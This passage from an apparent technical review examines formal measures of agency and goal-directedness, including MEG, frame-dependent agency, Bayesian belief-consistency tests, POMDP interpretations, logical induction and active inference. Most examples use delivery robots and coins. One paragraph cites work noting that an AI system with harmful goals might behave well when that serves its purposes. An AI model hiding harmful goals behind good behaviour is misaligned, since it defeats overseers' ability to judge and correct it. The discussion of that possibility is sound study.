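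Switching goals makes a hypothesis less probable, and at step 100 each switch adds about 6 to the agent's score. Correctly predicting a move instead of guessing among four directions subtracts at most 1.4, so the system has to pursue its new goal for at least five steps to offset the switch. The test therefore allows changes of goal as long as they are fairly rare.

Suppose our robot goes to the clinic when its battery is high and to the depot when it is low, each half the time. Its MEG is 0 if utility can depend only on where the robot ends up, because it goes to each place equally often, but 1 bit if utility can also depend on the battery level. MacDermott and colleagues allow such variables, and recommend including an agent's instructions when its goal depends on them. But if a hidden timer made the robot switch, and we didn't know to include the timer, we would conclude that the robot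 had no goal.

The robot passes Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would change its turns if someone swapped the roads. The number of agents the procedure finds depends on how we draw the diagram. It finds one if we treat the robot's choice at the junction as a single decision that takes the battery level into account, because both goals then have terminal arrows to that decision. It finds two if we treat the choices at high and low battery as separate decisions, because each then responds to its own goal.

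None of these tests measures unity of purpose. The robot that kept turning back to recharge would never deliver the parcel, but Orseau and colleagues' test could easily classify it as an agent that switches goals, because it made long, direct trips. It could also get a high MEG score if utility depended on its battery level, and it would adapt to a new road layout.

### Is goal-directedness objective?

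*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Its first examples are goals that an agent can't affect. If there is no cheese in the maze, every strategy is equally good for getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that wanders at random. A similar problem arises if we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, because a mouse that wants to reach the black hole can't fail.

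MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a utility it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. They also doubt that the proof covers the black hole, because we could describe the mouse's choices as leading to different states with the same utility.

But the formula gives 0 under that description too. If every policy has the same expected utility, a noisy maximiser acts completely at random, so it predicts behaviour no better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues also interpret the score as evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. For example, a mouse in an empty maze may want cheese very much, which we could test by putting cheese in the maze. Kenton and colleagues' procedure consists of experiments like this.

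Failure can also come from a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's capabilities and then how fully it uses them on a task. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this approach could, in theory, handle their examples of unreachable goals.

Their objection about how finely we specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour we have seen may fit both versions. For example, a tennis player who wins might have wanted just to win, or to win by a certain margin.

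Experiments can rule out some of these possibilities. If the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to a bowl of seeds, it probably didn't want only cheese. But no finite set of experiments covers every condition someone could add. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes separating the syntactic properties of goal representations from their semantic ones (roughly, how a system encodes a goal and what the goal refers to). This would help clarify what two descriptions disagree about, though it wouldn't by itself show which fits the mouse.

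For many purposes, we can use either of two descriptions of a goal if they predict the same behaviour in every situation we care about. The choice matters when an AI system moves to new situations where the descriptions predict different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are sympathetic to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

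They also doubt that the measures can work for several agents at once. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. Methods from game theory can solve small cases like this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits the measures in practice, though a quantity can be objective even if it is very hard to calculate.

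Another response is to look inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a system with harmful goals might behave well when that serves its purposes. They recommend combining behavioural tests with attempts to decode how the system represents its surroundings, so that we can judge its actions against what it believes. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this too, because a mouse might search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow, and two systems can have the same goal but encode it in completely different ways.

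### Agency and reference frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the doubt about goals to agency itself. They use a common definition of an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that checking each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, and they call a set of four such choices a reference frame.

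To draw a boundary around an agent, we have to choose what counts as part of it. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person is holding a stick, and we might count the stick as part of the person or as part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose procedure can find an agent when given one list of variables and no agent when given another. For goals, Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. We could say that doing this is its goal, and we need some further principle to dismiss that goal as trivial.

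Whether a system adapts also depends on what we count as a change. A robot that always turns left at a red sign and right at a green one adapts if any change in its actions counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Kenton and colleagues accept that the number of agents in a system can depend on how much detail its diagram includes. One example is a common design for learning systems, in which a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, because the critic aims to make accurate predictions and the actor aims for actions that the critic rates highly. A coarser diagram contains one agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

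Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples support. Several frames can be possible without being equally good. For example, the diagram with one agent is more useful if we want to know whether the whole learning system will try to influence its reward, because the incentive comes from the two parts working together. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that we could choose frames by how well they help us predict or explain behaviour, as Dennett does with his stances.

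## When internal states can be read as consistent beliefs and goals

An agent is internally coherent if its states relate to one another as beliefs and goals should. Before we can check this, we have to decide what the states stand for. Virgo and colleagues give an exact test for beliefs that makes this decision an explicit part of the definition. It needs three things:

- A machine, which has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and an update rule. The rule gives the probability that input $s$ moves the machine from state $y$ to state $y'$.
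- An interpretation map, which assigns to each state $y$ a belief $b_y$. This belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states of some world.
- A model of that world, which gives the probability $\kappa(h', s \mid h)$ that the world moves from hidden state $h$ to $h'$ and produces the input $s$ as it does so.

The machine is a physical system, and we can discover its update rule by experiment. The observer supplies the map and the model.

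Suppose the machine is in state $y$. According to the interpretation, it gives the following probability to the world moving to $h'$ and producing $s$:

$$P_y(h', s) = \sum_h b_y(h)\,\kappa(h', s \mid h).$$

Adding this up over all $h'$ gives $P_y(s)$, the probability it assigns to the input. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever $P_y(s) > 0$ and $s$ can move the machine from $y$ to $y'$,

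$$b_{y'}(h') = \frac{P_y(h', s)}{P_y(s)}.$$

This is Bayes's rule. The belief we attach to the new state must be the old belief updated on $s$. Virgo and colleagues call the general form of this condition the consistency equation. They also prove that if a deterministic machine satisfies it at every step, the belief we attach to its final state is the one a Bayesian would infer from the whole sequence of inputs.

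The delivery robot saw a barrier and left its belief at 0.2. If we read that number as the probability that the bridge is closed and keep our original model of the camera, the interpretation fails, because the equation requires 0.82 after a barrier. But suppose the robot's number never changes, and we choose a model in which barriers appear equally often whether the bridge is open or closed. Then 0.2 is the right belief after a barrier, and the interpretation passes. We can therefore describe the same update rule either as a failure to update or as perfect updating by a robot that believes its camera is useless.

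### Two machines that count

Virgo and colleagues illustrate the equation with machines that receive a series of heads and tails. The first machine keeps two counts, $i$ and $j$, both starting at 1. A head adds one to $i$ and a tail adds one to $j$.

We can read this machine as learning the bias of a coin. The hidden state $h$ is the coin's probability of landing heads, which never changes. The interpretation map assigns to the state $(i,j)$ a belief whose density is proportional to

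$$h^{\,i-1}(1-h)^{\,j-1}.$$

At the start, the distribution makes every bias equally likely. Its mean, $i/(i+j)$, is also the probability it gives to heads on the next toss. After three heads and one tail, the machine is in state (4,2) and its estimate is 4/6. After another head, the estimate is 5/7.

The map is consistent. A coin with bias $h$ lands heads with probability $h$, so after a head Bayes's rule multiplies the density by $h$, giving $h^{\,i}(1-h)^{\,j-1}$. The map assigns this same density to $(i+1,j)$, the state the machine enters after a head. The same argument works for tails.

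The machine stores two whole numbers and only adds one to them. Engineers often save work in this way. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, gives the example of the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something through noisy measurements. Its state consists of the parameters of a bell-shaped distribution, so each new measurement only changes those parameters. An engineer designs a machine to fit a chosen model, whereas Virgo and colleagues start with the machine and ask which models fit it.

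Their second machine stores only $k$, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can read it as deciding between two coins, one of which lands heads 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. A head is three times as likely from the first coin, so each head should multiply the odds in its favour by three, and each tail should divide them by three. If the odds start even, the probability of the first coin is

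$$\frac{3^k}{1+3^k}.$$

This is 3/4 when $k$ is 1 and 9/10 when $k$ is 2.

Nothing in the machine requires us to choose these two coins. If we choose biases of 0.7 and 0.3 instead, each head multiplies the odds by 7/3, and $k=2$ stands for a probability of about 0.84. That interpretation is also consistent, as is one in which the odds at $k=0$ are a hundred to one.

The second machine's interpretation also applies to the first machine, because the first machine's two counts determine their difference. Both interpretations satisfy the equation exactly in every state. After 39 heads and 37 tails, for example, the first machine's state is (40,38). On the first interpretation, it estimates the coin's bias at 0.51 and is almost certain that the coin is close to fair. On the second, it is 90 per cent sure that the coin lands heads three times in four.

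### A counter that runs out of room

Suppose the second machine can't count beyond 3 or below −3. If it is in state 3 and gets another head, it stays in state 3, so a head must leave the belief for that state unchanged. But a head raises the probability of the first coin unless that probability is already 0 or 1. So state 3 must represent certainty about which coin it is.

Both coins sometimes land tails, so a tail can't change a belief that is already certain. A tail moves the machine from state 3 to state 2, so state 2 must stand for the same certain belief. The same reasoning applies to each state down to −3. All seven states then stand for the same belief, so we can no longer read the machine as learning which coin it has.

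Other interpretations are still possible. For example, we could suppose that the coin has either two heads or two tails. State 0 then represents an even chance of each, the positive states represent certainty that the coin has two heads, and the negative states represent certainty that it has two tails. The first toss shows which kind of coin it is, and further tosses with the same result don't change the belief.

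In state 1, the machine assigns zero probability to a tail, so Bayes's rule doesn't specify what it should believe if one arrives. Going back to state 0 therefore doesn't violate the rule, even though the machine seems to lose the information it had. Virgo and colleagues call such an input subjectively impossible and allow any belief to follow it, much as any conclusion follows from a contradiction in logic. They also suggest stricter versions of the definition, including one that would require beliefs to make sense even after these inputs.

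We could also suppose that the hidden world is a scoreboard that shows heads minus tails for a series of random tosses and sticks at 3 and −3. If each state of the counter stands for certainty that the scoreboard shows the same number, every update is correct. This works for any machine without randomness, because we can always make the hidden world a copy of the machine. So we can easily find some consistent interpretation of these machines in which different states stand for different beliefs. Satisfying the equation is much harder with a map and a model that we had other reasons to choose.

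### What the equation settles

A given interpretation of a machine is either consistent or not, but the machine's dynamics alone don't determine which interpretation to use. Virgo and colleagues leave open that something outside the machine could determine this, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which all its states stand for the same belief and no input is informative. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) allows such interpretations, so even a doorstop can count as having a model of its surroundings. Richer interpretations require some transitions to be impossible. Suppose instead that any input could move the machine from any state to any other. Take one state and an input that has positive probability under the belief it stands for. Bayes's rule allows only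 one belief after that input, but the machine could end up in any state, so every state must stand for that belief.

Transition probabilities make no difference as long as they aren't zero. Suppose electrical noise gives our first counting machine a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any other state at each step. The machine would still work almost perfectly, but only trivial interpretations of it would be consistent. Taken literally, the definition therefore applies better to idealised machines than to real ones, whose memory can always be corrupted.

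Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a machine learns from what it observes. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes a version of the definition in which a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities, and applies it to controllers that counteract disturbances from their environment. Under certain assumptions, such a controller has a consistent interpretation in which its beliefs change over time to keep up with the environment but never depend on the controller's inputs. Similarly, if trains always run on time, we can read a clock's hands as a correct belief about where the 9:15 is, though the clock receives no information about trains.

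The equation doesn't involve the true environment. Suppose someone feeds the coin-counting machine heads and tails in strict alternation. The machine will become more and more certain that the coin is fair, and will keep giving the next toss a probability of about one half, even though the sequence is easy to predict. Its updates are still correct under its model, which treats the tosses as independent and so can't represent the pattern.

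### Adding goals

The machines so far have only beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the definition to machines that act. Each internal state now also determines an output, and the model says how the machine's actions affect the hidden world. The observer supplies a reward for each combination of hidden state and action, which completes a POMDP. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

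1. The beliefs satisfy the consistency equation, given the actions that the machine takes.
2. In every state $y$, the output is an optimal action for an agent with belief $b_y$, meaning one that maximises expected future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

Biehl and Virgo propose that an agent is a machine together with a POMDP that it solves in this sense. The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation, and its supposed actions need not affect the real world.

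Suppose the delivery robot takes the bridge if the number in its memory is below 0.3, and the high street otherwise. This rule is optimal with the robot's original utilities (1 for an open bridge, 0 for a closed one and 0.7 for the high street). A robot that correctly raised its number to 0.82 after seeing a barrier, and then took the bridge anyway, would meet the first condition but not the second. We could still interpret it as having consistent beliefs and goals if we changed the goal. The bridge has an expected utility of 0.18, so taking it is optimal if the high street is worth less than that.

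To show that the definition has interesting cases, Biehl and Virgo build a machine from a POMDP that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The POMDP has two hidden states, two actions and two observations. The machine's state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability of the first hidden state. Following Sondik's solution, the machine takes the first action if $m$ is below 0.1188 and the second otherwise.

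At $m = 0.5$, for example, it takes the second action. The model then gives the first hidden state a probability of 0.45 at the next step. The first observation has a probability of 0.9 in that state and 0.4 in the other, so if the machine receives it, the new belief should be

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648,$$

and this is the number to which the machine moves. If it receives the second observation, it moves to 0.12, which is just high enough for it to take the second action again.

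The definition also admits less interesting agents, since any deterministic machine satisfies it. We can let the hidden world be a copy of the machine, as before, and give a reward of 1 whenever the machine takes the action it was already going to take. The same construction made a twitching robot an expected utility maximiser, but here it covers the robot's internal states as well as its behaviour.

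McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for behaviour alone. For every deterministic policy, there is an imaginary environment and goal for which it is the only optimal policy. One such environment makes success impossible as soon as the system deviates from the policy. They doubt that attributing this belief to a real agent would often be useful, but their framework has no way to rank it below a more natural one. Such a ranking seems to me the main thing missing from the whole approach.

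McGregor and colleagues also show that the correct way to update an agent's beliefs can depend on its goal. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once but can't tell whether it has. Nine times in ten, its first move succeeds and takes it to a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise the move fails and takes it to a place that looks the same, where only action B would succeed. The agent should choose B for its second move, because that choice matters only if the first move failed.

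If an observer assumes that the agent is trying to succeed from now on, the agent will seem to believe that it is probably in the second place, even though the evidence favours the first by nine to one. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always attribute beliefs that follow Bayes's rule to an optimal agent of this kind, if we update those beliefs as though the agent had also learned that it hasn't succeeded yet. Alternatively, we can use ordinary updating and redefine the goal so that success can happen only once.

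### Exact beliefs and exact actions

Biehl and Virgo's definition allows no mistakes, whereas most tests of agency that start from behaviour allow some. If a computer rounds Sondik's $m$ to sixteen decimal places, its beliefs will soon differ very slightly from those Bayes's rule requires, and the interpretation fails. It also fails if the machine takes a second-best action in a single state it almost never enters. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these conditions for precision. They don't claim that the conditions are realistic for living things or that all agents are rational.

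Loosening the standard of optimality doesn't always let us read an agent's internal states as consistent beliefs and goals. McGregor and colleagues consider agents that do as well as possible with limited memory. In one such case, the best policy is random, and no attributed beliefs and goals update in the way their theorem describes.

Even when all the conditions hold, an interpretation captures less than we usually mean by someone's beliefs. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a jar of seven biscuits. Someone can believe that the jar holds seven biscuits without believing that it holds a number whose square is 49, although both descriptions fit the same jars. Their framework can't distinguish these beliefs because it specifies what the world would be like if a belief were true, but not how the agent represents that world.

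### The free energy principle

Neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle also treats a system's internal states as representing probability distributions over the outside world. Its updates are approximate. The system moves towards beliefs with low free energy, which is lowest when the belief is as close to the Bayesian answer as the system can represent. The principle also uses a different method to determine what each state represents.

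Virgo and colleagues reconstruct the method from versions of the theory published between 2019 and 2021. The method assumes that the long-run frequency of each combination of system and environment states no longer changes. For each sensor reading, we pair the average internal state with the average external state that occur with it. An internal state then stands for a bell-shaped belief centred on the external state it is paired with.

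Suppose that, over a long period, whenever a thermostat's sensor outputs 3 volts, a number in its memory averages 40 and the room averages 20 degrees. Then a 40 in memory represents the belief that the room is about 20 degrees.

This method largely removes the observer's choice. As McGregor and colleagues put it, work on the principle tends to look for a single privileged belief for each state, whereas they study all the beliefs that we could attribute. The disadvantage is that the model comes from the actual environment. Biehl and Virgo object that it therefore can't differ from that environment, which makes it hard to describe an agent that reasons well from a false picture of the world. Consider Levine's drone, whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. With an interpretation map, we can say that the drone believes it has reached the customer. If we paired its internal states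 with the places where they usually occur, the same state would apparently stand for being over a highway. (Biehl and Virgo add that a more recent proposal from within the free energy literature does let the model differ from the environment.)

The assumption of a steady pattern also excludes some simple cases. For example, the method can't assign beliefs to the coin-counting machine, because the machine's counts keep growing and never reach a steady pattern. The consistency equation doesn't require this assumption.

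The two approaches represent goals differently too. In active inference, which extends the free energy principle to action, a goal is a probability distribution over the observations that the agent would like to receive. In Levine's example, a creature's goal distribution gives almost all its probability to a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is therefore surprising to the creature, so it puts on a coat. If $g(x)$ is the probability that the goal distribution gives to observation $x$, we can translate it into a utility by taking logarithms:

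$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t).$$

Minimising this kind of surprise is therefore the same as maximising an expected utility. But in active inference, the agent's objective also includes the information it expects to gain. An agent that solves a POMDP seeks information only when it might lead to more reward later. After its last ever delivery, our robot might still drive past the bridge to see whether it was open. This could be a good choice under active inference, but it would not be optimal in a POMDP that rewards deliveries and penalises battery use.

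Virgo and colleagues suggest that the free energy principle may contain a useful idea for choosing between interpretations, which is to prefer the one whose model is closest to the true environment. That seems a good way to choose among consistent interpretations, but it shouldn't be part of the definition of consistency, because a coherent agent can be badly wrong about its environment. They don't know whether the beliefs assigned under the principle satisfy their own consistency equation. Any such equation would have to describe approximate updating in continuous time, and nobody had written one down when Virgo and colleagues compared the two approaches.

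## Consistency over time and under limited computation

An agent that plans ahead usually stores some of its results so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. The stored numbers should be consistent with each other, and we can often check this a few entries at a time. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* starts with the table of Fibonacci numbers mentioned earlier, in which each entry should be the sum of the two before it.

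A table can pass every check of this kind and still be wrong. One that begins 2, 1, 3, 4, 7 passes them all, but the Fibonacci sequence begins 1, 1. The checks guarantee a correct table only if the first two entries are also correct.

### The Bellman equation

For an agent, the useful thing to store is the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there if it acts as well as possible. These values should satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

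$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that this leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

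Suppose our delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery, which ends the task. The rest of the journey costs 3 from the high street and 5 from the towpath, and it costs 1 to reach either of them from the depot. There is no discount. The correct values are 7 for the high street, 5 for the towpath and 6 for the depot, but a memory fault has changed the towpath's value to 9:

| State | Stored value | Value according to the equation |
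|---|---|---|
| High street | 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Towpath | 9 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Depot | 6 | the larger of 7 − 1 and 9 − 1, which is 8 |

At the depot, the robot compares 7 − 1 with 9 − 1 and takes the towpath. It ends up with 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 when it could have had 6, so it loses 2 on every trip without anyone trading with it.

The check fails at the towpath and at the depot. If the robot now recalculates the depot's value from the neighbouring values, it will store 8, and the depot will pass the check even though its value is now wrong. Only a check at the towpath would then find the fault. Some faults are harmless. For example, if the towpath's value had changed to 2, the robot would still have taken the high street.

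Without a discount or a deadline, wrong values can pass the check because they agree with each other. Suppose the robot can move between the depot and the high street for free, and both have a stored value of 20. Each value equals the other and exceeds what the robot would get by delivering, so both pass, and the robot drives back and forth forever. A discount of 0.9 would expose the error, because each value would have to be 0.9 times the other. The checks also can't detect a mistaken map, because they rely on the robot's own estimate of where each action leads.

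Wentworth considers agents that care only about the state at a final time. His example is a game in which a player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, using any of four operations each turn. From 23, the player can move to 22, 23, 25 or 70. The value of 23 with five turns left must equal the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left. This is true whichever final numbers the player wants, so we can discover, without knowing an agent's goal, that it isn't maximising any utility over final states.

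This no longer works if the agent can also receive rewards along the way, because any table of values then fits some set of rewards. If driving along the towpath were itself worth 4 to the robot, 9 would be the right value to store.

### An axiom about time

The Bellman equation assumes that an agent's goals take the form of rewards that add up over time, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't guarantee. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences make it true.

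Bowling and colleagues begin with an agent that ranks lotteries over finite histories and satisfies the four axioms. We can then define the reward for each step as how much it changes the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so an agent with limited memory might be unable to calculate it. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference.

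Let $t$ be a single step, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with that step added at the beginning. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as an indifference between two lotteries, but it is easier to read in terms of utilities:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big] \quad \text{for all } A \text{ and } B,$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1. Adding the same step before two lotteries may therefore shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. If $\gamma(t) = 1$ and a coin toss will give the agent either a good afternoon or a bad one, it must not care whether a ten-minute wait comes before the good afternoon or before the bad one.

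The axiom implies that $u(t \cdot h) - \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ is the same for every history $h$. If we call this amount $r(t)$, we get

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The utility of a history is an immediate reward plus the discounted utility of the rest, as in the Bellman equation. Bowling and colleagues prove that a utility function of this form can represent preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

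Some sensible preferences violate the fifth axiom. Suppose a clinic needs one box of gloves and one box of masks, and the robot will stop at two shops that each sell both. At the second shop, it should prefer whichever item it didn't buy at the first. Its preference there reverses depending on the first purchase, so no reward that depends only on the latest step can represent it. We can solve this by including the robot's cargo in its observations. Buying masks with gloves on board then counts as a different step from buying masks with nothing on board.

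Bowling and colleagues give another example, where an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. If it dislikes variance enough, it will choose the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. They trace this to the fifth axiom, but such a strong dislike of variance also violates independence, because the agent would rather have 0 for certain than toss a coin for 0 or 1, even though it prefers 1 to 0.

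The original four axioms also limit what rewards can express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they exclude goals that an agent can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. An autonomous taxi, for example, would need an exact rate for trading safety against speed.

### The cost of full coherence

No agent in a detailed world can store a value for every state or check them all. Engineers often train a neural network to estimate the values instead, and its estimates may not be exactly consistent with each other. *Agency and Coherence* quotes Yudkowsky's view that limited minds can still obey local relations that add up to something coherent. He compares this to arithmetic, in which a long chain of valid steps ends in a true statement about numbers even though nobody has checked it for every number.

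A comment on that essay questions whether perfect coherence is worth the extra time it takes. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake, while another makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but takes 1 per cent less time over each step. Even if a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent is more likely to win any race of up to 68 steps.

Full coherence of beliefs takes a lot of computation, and it also rules out some reasonable uncertainty. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that this is too much to ask where mathematics is concerned. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since this is a mathematical truth, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a coherent agent must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't calculated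 the digit and reasonably gives it a one in ten chance of being a 7 is therefore incoherent.

More computing power won't solve this problem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider ways of assigning probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic that give every theorem a probability of 1 and respect every provable relation between sentences. No computer program can calculate such probabilities. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that approaches the right number, but we can never tell how far off the latest guess is, or in which direction. Mercier and colleagues consider this no more useful to us than having no procedure, and contrast it with statistical methods that also work only in the long run but come with some guarantee about how fast they improve.

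### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues replace full consistency with a weaker condition that a computer program can meet. They imagine a market in which every mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a reasoner sets a price for every sentence, which represents its degree of belief in that sentence, and must buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes more and more theorems.

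A trader is a rule for deciding what to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Each day, a trader's holdings have a value under every way of labelling sentences true or false that the theorems published so far allow. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

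Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and it then gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a published theorem shows that at least one of two such sentences is true. If the sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, then ten shares of each cost $5 together and must be worth at least $10.

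This condition is much weaker than avoiding every Dutch book. A logical inductor may lose money to a trader with unlimited computing power, and it may also lose a limited amount to an efficient trader.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can always find suitable prices. Each day, it combines the orders of a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combined order can earn almost nothing. This requires traders to respond smoothly to prices. For example, a sentence might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would make money at any price. But if the trader has to change gradually from buying to selling, it does neither at some price in between.

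The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying it low and selling it high. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem has a limiting price of $1. But full coherence holds only in the limit. We could replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones and still have a logical inductor. No program can calculate in advance how long a theorem's price will take to get close to $1, because we could then use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do.

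A logical inductor can still learn things before anyone proves them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2. For each $n$, the claim that it does so on input $n$ is easy to write down but slow to verify. For large enough $n$, the inductor gives the $n$th claim a probability close to 1 by day $n$, even if verifying it would take much longer. Similarly, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each of them about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

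Logical induction therefore still connects good beliefs with avoiding exploitation, but it doesn't require beliefs to be consistent on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues consider their algorithm impractical, and it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proposes a similar standard for an agent that faces a long series of choices. The agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to get high rewards, and follow those that yield the rewards they predict.

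### Active inference

Active inference reduces the work of updating beliefs by letting an agent settle for the best belief in a limited set. Suppose the robot can store only 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 as the probability that the bridge is closed. It starts at 0.2 and sees a barrier. Bayes's rule gives 0.82, which it can't store, so it gives each possible belief $q$ a score called its variational free energy:

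$$F(q) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{p(x,z)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \log p(x).$$

Here $x$ is the observation, $z$ is the hidden state, and $p(x,z)$ is the joint probability the agent previously assigned to them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from the posterior given by Bayes's rule, and is zero only if the two are the same. Since $\log p(x)$ doesn't depend on $q$, the belief with the lowest free energy is the closest to that posterior.

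In this case, $p(x,z)$ is 0.18 for a barrier and a closed bridge, and 0.04 for a barrier and an open one. Beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have free energies of 2.42, 1.77 and 1.52, so the robot moves to 0.8. This belief slightly violates the exact consistency equation from the previous section, but Levine explains that the agent in return never has to calculate $p(x)$, which is a sum over every hidden state. The sum is easy for one bridge but can be far too long for a detailed world.

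As the previous section explained, the agent's goal is a probability distribution $g$ over observations, and it also values information. It therefore chooses a policy $\pi$ with a low expected free energy:

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; x_t),$$

where $I_\pi(z_t; x_t)$ is the amount of information that the agent expects the observation at time $t$ to give it about the hidden state. With its sign reversed, the first term is the expected utility of the policy, taking $\sum_t \log g(x_t)$ as the utility. Levine describes the information term as a cheaper substitute for the planning that an expected utility maximiser must do to work out how much information is worth.

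Not every version of active inference uses this formula. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats choosing an action as predicting the agent's future sensations, and uses standard approximation methods that don't involve expected free energy or the free energy principle.

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, work out when an agent that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. They give each state with reward $R$ a probability in the goal distribution proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $\beta$ measures how much the agent cares about reward. If the agent can see the state and looks one step ahead, it maximises

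$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R] + H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the next state, a measure of how uncertain it is.

Suppose one route always takes the robot to the clinic's front door, which has a reward of 1. Another takes it to the front door or the back door with equal probability, and the back door has a reward of 0.8. The certain route scores $\beta$ and the uncertain one scores $0.9\beta + 0.69$. If $\beta$ is 10, the certain route scores higher, with 10 against 9.69. If $\beta$ is 5, the uncertain route scores higher, with 5.19 against 5.

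In the second case, the robot violates independence. It prefers the front door to the back door, so it should prefer the front door to a coin toss between them. The violations disappear only as $\beta$ grows without limit. The agent then maximises expected reward and uses entropy only to break ties.

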